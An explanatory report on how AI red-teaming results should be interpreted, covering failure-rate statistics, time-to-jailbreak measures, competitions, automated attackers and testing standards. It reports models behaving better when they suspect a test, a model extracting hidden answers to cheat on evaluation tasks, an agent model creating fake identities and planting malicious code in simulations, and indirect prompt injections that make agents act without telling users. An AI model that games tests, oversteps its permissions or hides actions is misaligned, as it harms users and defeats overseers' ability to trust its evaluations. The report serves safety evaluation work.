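One reproducible jailbreak proves that a model can fail, provided somebody has checked that the output is as harmful as it looks. This is true even if the tester chose the prompt at random, made 10,000 attempts or got lucky. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

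Such a finding can be valuable even without a rate. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of the defences and users would not have encountered it directly.

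A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from some population and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials.

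If a model gets through a test of 1,000 prompts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3%. In a popular product, that rate could still mean many failures. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of passing this test, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 90% chance. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers would need to run almost 30,000 prompts to cut the second model's chance of passing to 5%.

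Kaur nevertheless objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, without a failure only about once in 200 tries. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against common failures. The evidence is weak only when failures are rare, as are many of the catastrophic ones that policymakers care about most.

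Even the 0.3% limit assumes that the 1,000 prompts are independent, but test writers tend to produce variations on the same idea. Kaur gives an example in which prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within each family are mildly correlated. By a standard approximation, 1,000 such prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, which would raise the upper limit to roughly 1%.

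The limit also applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Since the real queries were mostly ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

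An adaptive attacker's prompts are even further from a random sample. A skilled red-teamer reads each answer before choosing the next prompt, so 100 prompts in one campaign amount to a single trial. Kaur thinks counting them as 100 trials is the most likely way for testers to make their own results look better than they are. For a second trial, a different person would have to start over without the first tester's notes.

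A failed campaign is then stronger evidence of safety when the method distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models. If an attack team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure against a new model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants testers to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability and report how often they elicit it. The success rate against acceptably safe models is harder to measure because someone must first decide which models qualify.

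Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a model with no violations in one test can still commit them in another. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the opposite ranking, with Astra carrying out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and planted malicious code in simulated open-source projects.

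Both results can be correct. UK AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment and turned off the classifiers meant to block such actions, to see what Astra would attempt. OpenAI's result of zero holds for situations like those in its test, and UK AISI's situations were evidently different.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Red teams can instead estimate how much money, skill or time an attacker needs to cause a failure. These amounts can differ widely for the same success rate. Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs a cent. If the developer doesn't monitor for abuse, the attacker spends a dollar on average to succeed. If the developer closes accounts after five suspicious requests, the attacker may need dozens of accounts.

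Measuring the effort an attack takes also distinguishes models that would get the same result on a pass-or-fail test. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. The institute timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes, and the later one took more than seven hours.

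The institute attributes such gains to extra layers of defence and says progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science benchmark and its resistance to attacks collected in a large public competition. Newer versions can also be easier to break. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the models' system card, OpenAI noticed during testing that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted when they refuse.

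The institute's most recent published time, from spring 2026, is the roughly six hours it spent on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour figure concerns biology rather than hacking, so the difference between the two does not show a decline. Outsiders spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without success, but this gives only a minimum for the effort required, at least for people with the same skills and access.

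Red-team results depend heavily on the access testers have. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so the testers could probe the others. An outsider would have had none of this and would probably have needed longer to find weaknesses. UK AISI likewise expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. But a criminal group can keep trying for months after release.

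A deeper problem with using time to measure safety is that the first break takes much longer than the second. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required the expert to invent a new method. Once somebody publishes such a method, anyone can copy it until the developer fixes the flaw. A time-to-jailbreak figure therefore shows how long it took to find a break on one date. It needs to be paired with a measure of how quickly the developer notices and fixes breaks.

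In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four frontier models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A price is easier for a regulator to interpret than a success rate, because the regulator can compare it with what a given attacker could afford. But the price depends on which attacks the testers knew, and it will fall as better ones spread.

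Developers sometimes report how much effort they put into searching. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. This shows that OpenAI took the search seriously, but readers can't use it to estimate how much effort an attacker would need without knowing how much the searches found per hour.

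Effort-based measures have the same grading problems, since someone must still decide when the model has "broken". UK AISI counts an attack as strong when the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk, because the measure does not account for whether a novice could use the answer.

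### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which has become harder to assume. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it is being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness". Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and that it is safe to assume future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course.

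Evaluators usually detect awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The percentages alone don't show whether the newer model noticed tests less often or mentioned them less often. The written reasoning can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gives an example in which a model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear which situation the model has inferred.

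A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a safety test if it changes the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

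This is better evidence than counting remarks about tests, because only the extra line differed. But it comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Cheating on a programming task is also different from giving a user instructions for a weapon. Still, a model that behaves better when told it is in a benchmark may also behave better when it works this out itself, which would make its measured failure rate too low.

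A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may also do things it would avoid if it thought real people were at risk. This is a possible objection to UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, and the only sure way to answer it would be to observe the model in situations it believes are real. The objection applies less to a jailbreak that yields working instructions for a weapon, because the instructions work whatever the model believed.

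Models can also distort a result by exploiting the test. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. This was a capability evaluation, but a red team that relies on automated scoring faces the same risk.

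One partial remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final reply and graded the results automatically. These prompts should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and they come from the population a developer most wants to know about. OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that the original conditions are hard to reconstruct faithfully. The method is also better suited to finding common failures than rare attacks, because a sample of ordinary traffic will contain few people trying to build a weapon.

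## Testing at scale with experts, crowds and automated attackers

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it when it is written in another language or sent as a picture. UK AISI notes that an attacker may also get past a separate monitoring model by using a language that the main model understands and the monitor doesn't. Testing a general-purpose model thoroughly therefore requires repeating each test under many conditions.

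Suppose a developer worries about 20 kinds of harm in 10 languages. Users can type, speak or upload images, and the model can run with five different sets of tools, from none to full control of a computer. That makes 20 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 combinations, and 50 attempts at each produce 150,000 outputs. If a person takes two minutes to judge an output, reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The developer has to repeat this for every new version of the model.

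Even this test could miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 50 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate for that combination is probably below 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take 1,000 attempts per combination and 100,000 hours of review.

Testers skip most of the grid, which is sensible for many combinations. For example, a model's insults probably don't change much when it gains access to a calendar. But a good result in one combination can be weak evidence about similar ones. UK AISI found uneven protection even within a single category of misuse, where models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

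### Expert campaigns

In an expert campaign, a developer has specialists attack a model for a few hours to several months. The developer gives them access, instructions and a format for recording results. The testers return their prompts and the model's outputs, usually with a risk rating and their reasons for it.

Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, Reflection AI bought 1,000 hours of red-teaming from one contractor, Handshake, and 500 from another, Mercor, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The testers covered 13 categories of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, across several versions of the model. An even split would give each category about 115 hours for all the versions combined, which is less than three weeks of full-time work for one person.

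Reflection AI trained Beam on the failures from earlier rounds, so the testing helped repair the model as well as provide information about it. But the company's account of the campaign doesn't give the number of testers or failures, so outsiders can't work out what each finding cost. The company also made more than 2,000 attempts of its own over 96 hours, a little over 1% of the 150,000 in the example.

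Even a much larger total, such as the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, doesn't show how much of such a grid the testers covered.

Experts are most useful when nobody yet knows what to test for. Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into strings that people can't easily read. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this led OpenAI to build tests of whether one model could encrypt a message for another to decipher.

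Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use it at scale. It can also harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) adds that most people able to do expert testing at scale already work for the AI labs. It gives no headcount to support this, but if it is right, a developer that wants more outside experts has to hire from a small pool or train new ones.

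### Public competitions and exercises

Competitions draw on a much larger pool of testers and pay only for results. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI held what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools, through a website that hid the models' names. For example, they tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records, and to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a customer despite having information that the customer was 14. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

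Gray Swan ran a narrower competition in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants hid harmful instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out the instruction and, in nearly every scenario, give the user no sign that it had done so.

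| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

The last row understates the cost because it leaves out the platform, the computing, the judging and the unpaid hours of participants who won nothing. The price of a finding also depends on the target. In the later competition, participants made about 12 attempts per success against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Findings should therefore become more expensive as models improve.

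Participants also reuse whatever works, so 62,000 successes do not mean 62,000 separate flaws. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five reusable attack templates, one of which worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five each came from a single participant, which suggests that a competition with hundreds of entrants is partly a way to find a few exceptional attackers.

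Competitions examine a few questions in great depth. The 2025 attempts averaged about 1,900 per pairing of model and scenario, compared with 50 per combination in the example. But the organisers had to think of the scenarios first, and effort was uneven because participants could switch between scenarios.

Publishing the results can also be dangerous, because anyone can copy a working attack. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks on an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed one. They gave the full collection only to British and American government institutes. A competition may therefore produce excellent evidence that most outside researchers can't inspect.

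Public exercises are meant to bring in people whom developers wouldn't normally hire. Kennedy and colleagues describe three from late 2024, all run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. An online exercise with NIST was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, invent travel facts or reveal film spoilers. Organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software from four companies during a three-day event at a security conference. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries and their languages.

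This is probably the best available method for the language and culture part of the grid. A tester in Jakarta may recognise an ethnic slur that neither a contractor in California nor an AI grader would catch. Kennedy and colleagues also say that the Singapore exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks, and that most countries developing AI could adopt the approach at scale. Their evidence that it could be adopted so widely is that organisers managed to run three exercises. Their paper doesn't report how many failures the participants found or what the exercises cost.

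### Automated attackers

An automated attacker runs a loop in which an attacking model writes an input, the target model answers, and a grader scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the answer and the score to write a better input. People supply the goal and the definition of success at the start, and they get back a set of working inputs and the number of tries each one took. Some developers instruct an existing model to play the attacker. Others also retrain it during the process so that it gets better at writing inputs that score well.

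Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to run such an attacker, called Shade, against Beam. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each of 250 scenarios in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other harmful content, or up to 50,000 in all. Single attempts rarely worked in any area. With repeated attempts, Shade broke fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios but most of the others. A tester who gave up after a dozen refusals would have judged the model much safer.

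An attacker's ability to adapt matters as much as the number of tries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after trying only a fixed list of old attacks. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the result shows that these defences can fail but gives little indication of how little computing power would be enough. It is still a strong reason not to trust a defence just because it withstands a fixed list of attacks.

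Automated attackers often start from attacks that people discovered. Gray Swan trains Shade on techniques from its public competitions. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more prompts like those its red-teamers had written, creating a test the company could easily repeat.

One weakness of automation is that an attacking model learns to produce outputs that its grader scores highly, so some of its "successes" may only be the grader's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

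Automated attackers also become less useful as models learn to resist them. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In tests based on the same approach, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks using hidden instructions, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI has also retired two older tests of this kind because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. A score close to 100% may show that the model is robust, or only that this attacker can no longer find its weaknesses. Testers need a different attacker to tell which, so OpenAI keeps some of its attackers out of training.

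### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers on the same 29 scenarios. The humans were entrants in an online competition with more than 500 participants, and the automated attacker was a search program that made up to 800 queries per scenario. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the crowd, since many people tried each scenario and the search was run only once. Individuals did less well than the crowd as a whole. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

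Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website of hacking puzzles in which players try to extract a secret from a language model. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who typed everything by hand. Successful manual attempts were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones.

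But the users chose their own methods. People who can write an attack program may already be better hackers, and they have little reason to write one for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation from patterns of activity, and they think they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which built Crucible.

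The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. In the Crucible data, a person chose the approach behind every program and often switched between code and typing, so the study shows that people with programs tend to beat people without them. The competition shows that a large crowd can beat one program working alone. Both used models from 2025 or earlier. Since then, attacking models have become much more capable and the best-defended targets harder to break, so the gap between people and programs may have moved in either direction.

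It is less clear whether programs can invent attacks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search's attempts, only variations on ideas already in the literature or online. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives a more favourable result. Its system succeeded 75% of the time against an open-weight Llama model using only attacks devised by people, and 78% using only attacks it had proposed itself. With both, it reached 82% according to the paper's table and 86% according to its text. The system's own proposals therefore worked, though they may still have been variations on known ideas.

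Novelty may matter less than it seems for getting past safeguards. Promises of reward and threats of punishment were among the most effective strategies in the late-2025 competition, and researchers had described both long before. Novelty matters much more for noticing a new kind of harm. A program designed to look for nine kinds of failure isn't designed to report a tenth, but people can notice one by chance, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o's voice imitation.

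### The work that automation leaves

Automation could remove most of the labour in the 3,000-combination example. An attacking model can write all 150,000 prompts, and an AI grader can check the outputs before people do. Suppose 1% of the outputs are real failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the safe outputs. It would flag 4,320 outputs, which people could review in 144 hours at two minutes each, instead of spending 5,000 hours on all 150,000.

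The grader would also miss 150 failures among the more than 145,000 outputs it didn't flag. If reviewers spent another 100 hours checking a random sample of 3,000 of those outputs, they could expect to find about three of the failures. That would suggest the grader misses some failures, but three examples are too few to show what the missed failures have in common. If the grader can't detect failures in one language or one kind of harm, the reviewers may never notice.

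Even so, 244 hours is a twentieth of the original working time. The shortage of labour looks solvable for harms that an ordinary reader can recognise in two minutes. Current practice already resembles this arrangement, since Reflection AI's safety staff reviewed by hand the violations that its automated attackers found.

Grading attempts in specialist subjects requires expertise. Gray Swan graded each of Shade's biology attempts against five or six criteria, such as whether the answer gave workable culture conditions and a complete sequence of steps. An attempt needed at least 13 of 18 points to count as a success. Somebody with laboratory experience has to write such criteria for each scenario and check that the grader applies them properly. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder, because judging the output of a more capable model takes more knowledge.

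A few specialist subjects can take up most of the review time. Suppose two of the 20 harms are biological and chemical weapons, which together account for a tenth of the 4,320 flagged outputs. If an expert needs half an hour for each, those 432 outputs would take 216 hours, compared with 130 hours for all the others. The developer would need five or six weeks of a weapons expert's time for every new version, and a faster attacking model would only add to the outputs waiting for review.

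Some tests are difficult to automate. Reflection AI left biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking out of its simulated agent tests, partly because it found them hard to simulate realistically. The law also restricts what testers may generate when testing child safety, so the company tested for child sexual exploitation using only legally permitted text and developed the prompts with specialists.

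People also have to draw up the grid of scenarios to test. An automated attacker can try a scenario 200 times, but someone must first imagine that a shopping assistant might sell a gun to a child, and decide whether that scenario deserves the budget more than a fraudulent phone call in Tagalog. These choices depend on knowing how people commit crimes and how they use the product, which extra computing power doesn't provide.

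## Which standards exist and what they leave open

Two developers will choose the same scenarios and count failures in the same way only if something makes them. That is the usual job of a standard, and critics who say red-teaming has none are partly wrong. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and trade groups have published a good deal of guidance on testing AI. A standard can fix six different things, and most of this guidance fixes only the easier ones:

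- vocabulary, so that everyone means the same thing by "jailbreak"
- process, the steps a team goes through, such as writing down a threat model before it starts
- test method, which covers the version of the model, the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader
- pass mark, the result that counts as good enough
- tester competence, what testers must know or prove before anyone relies on their work
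- reporting format, what testers write down and who may read it

The two hypothetical phishing teams could have shared a vocabulary, a process and a reporting format and still reached opposite verdicts on the same model. To get a single verdict, the company would have had to give both teams the same method and pass mark.

### Names for attacks and steps for teams

In July 2024, when the red-teaming guidelines ordered by President Biden were due, NIST published AI 600-1, a generative AI profile that accompanies its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile lists 12 risks and suggests actions to address them, including red-teaming. It describes red teams made up of experts, ordinary users, or people working with AI, and notes that the quality of the results depends on the team's background. It doesn't specify how many attacks a team should try or how many successful attacks are too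 many.

NIST has since done more on vocabulary. In November 2026, it released a draft (NIST, 2026) that classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft includes a new index of attacks on AI agents, which it calls "Agentic SI Systems". Recent American documents have "SI" in their titles because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

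NIST's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to make voluntary agreements with developers. The remit does not include the power to require a test.

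Other organisations keep similar catalogues. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, maintains ATLAS, a public list of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. In January 2025 it added a red-teaming guide that covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use.

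When testers use a shared name for an attack, readers learn roughly what the testers tried but little about how hard they tried. One team may record "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material a model will read) after pasting in a single sentence, while another may record it after optimising a thousand strings.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published reports on how developers assess dangerous capabilities and work with outside assessors. The reports are useful accounts of practice, but the forum represents the companies whose models are being tested.

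ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, on red-teaming, would address the critics' concerns most directly. It belongs to a series on testing AI by two international standards bodies. ISO gives its scope as terminology, the identification of risks and attack vectors, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, in line with existing software testing standards. Based on that scope, it would define vocabulary and process, and perhaps some of the method, but would not set a pass mark. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when its members can't yet agree on a full standard.

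ISO registered the TS 42119-7 project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, and publication comes at stage 60. DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as an approved work item (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*).

Another part of the series, 42119-8, would cover method in more detail. It deals with the quality and safety of systems that generate text from prompts, with red-teaming as one way to assess them, and ISO says it will explain how to interpret and document results. Singapore proposed the project, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* describes its aim as standardised approaches to benchmarking and red-teaming. A working group has prepared a draft, but it builds on 42119-7, which isn't finished. For now, testers have 42119-2 (ISO, 2025), an overview of how to apply the software-testing standards to AI.

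Europe has a finished AI security standard, ETSI EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, it requires security testing before release, including tests for misuse and manipulation, and encourages developers to use independent testers who know AI systems. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has reason to stress the use of independent testers.

The European Commission's 2023 request for harmonised standards to support the EU AI Act concerned high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of general-purpose models with Article 55 duties have had to look to the code of practice instead.

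### Precise methods for everything except red-teaming

Guidance on method exists, and some of it is exact, but nearly all of it concerns benchmarks and capability evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST presented a draft, AI 800-2, on running benchmarks so that others can reproduce the results, and conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". For a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST analysed the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, using a type of statistical model that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the AI. This often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do.

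A third draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and concerns uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Measuring uplift helps a government decide which models to worry about, but it doesn't show whether a model's safeguards would hold against someone trying to get round them.

NIST has also taken a step away from common tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". This is sensible when organisations have different systems, as a hospital and a bank do, but two organisations could both follow the framework correctly and produce results that can't be compared.

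The gap is clearest in the first best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The July 2026 guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping logs. But NAAIMES (2026) excludes "red-team testing", even where testers can automate it, as well as tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

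The institutes omitted this because benchmarks are easier to agree on, not because they lack expertise. They include some of the most experienced attackers of AI models anywhere. The members plan more guidance, especially on agents, and several have published essays on questions they consider open. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system instead of the model alone. France's advises evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change it.

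UK AISI has done more on safeguards by itself. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) proposed core principles for testing the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledged that AI progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and set out the new practices UK AISI considers most urgent. UK AISI hopes the best practice that results from this planned work "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

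Of the documents in the table below, only the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) sets any pass mark.

| Document | What it fixes | Binding? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Vocabulary, process | No | Published July 2024 |
| NIST attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Vocabulary | No | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 |
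| NIST benchmark practices (AI 800-2) | Method and reporting, for benchmarks | No | Comments on first draft closed March 2026 |
| NIST uplift practices (SP 2400-801) | Method, for capability evaluations | No | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Process | No | Draft, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview | Process | No | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red-teaming | Vocabulary, process | No | In preparation |
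| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text generators | Method, reporting | No | Working-group draft |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Process | Only where a law or contract cites it | Published |
| EU harmonised standards | Nothing yet for Article 55 | Voluntary, but a route to compliance | 2023 request covered high-risk systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Vocabulary | No | Published, with updates |
| OWASP guides | Vocabulary, process | No | Published |
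| Frontier Model Forum reports | Process | No | Published |
| NAAIMES guidance | Method and reporting, for benchmarks | No | Published July 2026 |
| UK AISI October post | Nothing yet | No | Plan for best practice |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Process, method, pass mark | Formally voluntary, but supports official registration | In effect since 1 November 2025 |

The standards in the table hardly address tester competence. ETSI's standard encourages relevant expertise but doesn't define it. The Chinese standard requires providers to train and examine the people who label training data, but its test methods don't require the same for the people who judge a model's answers.

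### China's question banks

The letters GB/T mark a national standard as recommended rather than compulsory. This one is mainly for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the system for registering those services with the authorities. A provider that ignores the standard may therefore find it harder to register, even though it is only recommended.

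The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An assessor tests the model with three banks of questions:

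| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 2,000, with 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for keyword lists or classifiers | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, on each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with 20 for each of the first 17 risks | 300 | 95% refused |
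| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The banks must cover every language and type of content the service supports, and their maintainers must update them at least monthly. The questions in the last row are a good addition because they prevent a model from passing by refusing everything. They must touch on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which a cautious developer might otherwise have the model refuse to discuss.

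The samples are large enough to show fairly reliably whether a model meets the pass mark of at most 10% unsafe answers. A model that answers unsafely 12% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing the human-graded check, while a model at 8% would have about a 99% chance. But the pass mark is generous, since a model can give 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 and still pass.

It is also an average over all 31 risks, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those, so a model could fail every one and lose only 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, if 20 of the 500 questions in the bank were on promoting terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. Failing all 12 would be a 4% failure rate, within the 5% allowed. A model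 that promoted terrorism whenever asked could therefore probably pass both tests if it did well on everything else.

The standard fixes the size and topics of the question banks, but whoever prepares the assessment writes the questions. If one provider writes blunt requests that any model would refuse and another disguises its requests, a score of 95% for the first would be less impressive than 91% for the second.

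The model tests also don't include an adaptive attacker, someone who reads a refusal and tries again. The assessor draws questions from a bank and scores the answers. To address deliberate attacks, the standard requires providers to monitor what users type. The assessor checks this by reviewing documents, including the plan for detecting malicious inputs and the monitoring logs, and can approve this item without attacking the model. None of the 31 risks explicitly covers helping users make weapons or break into computers, although an assessor might fit these under national security or illegal content.

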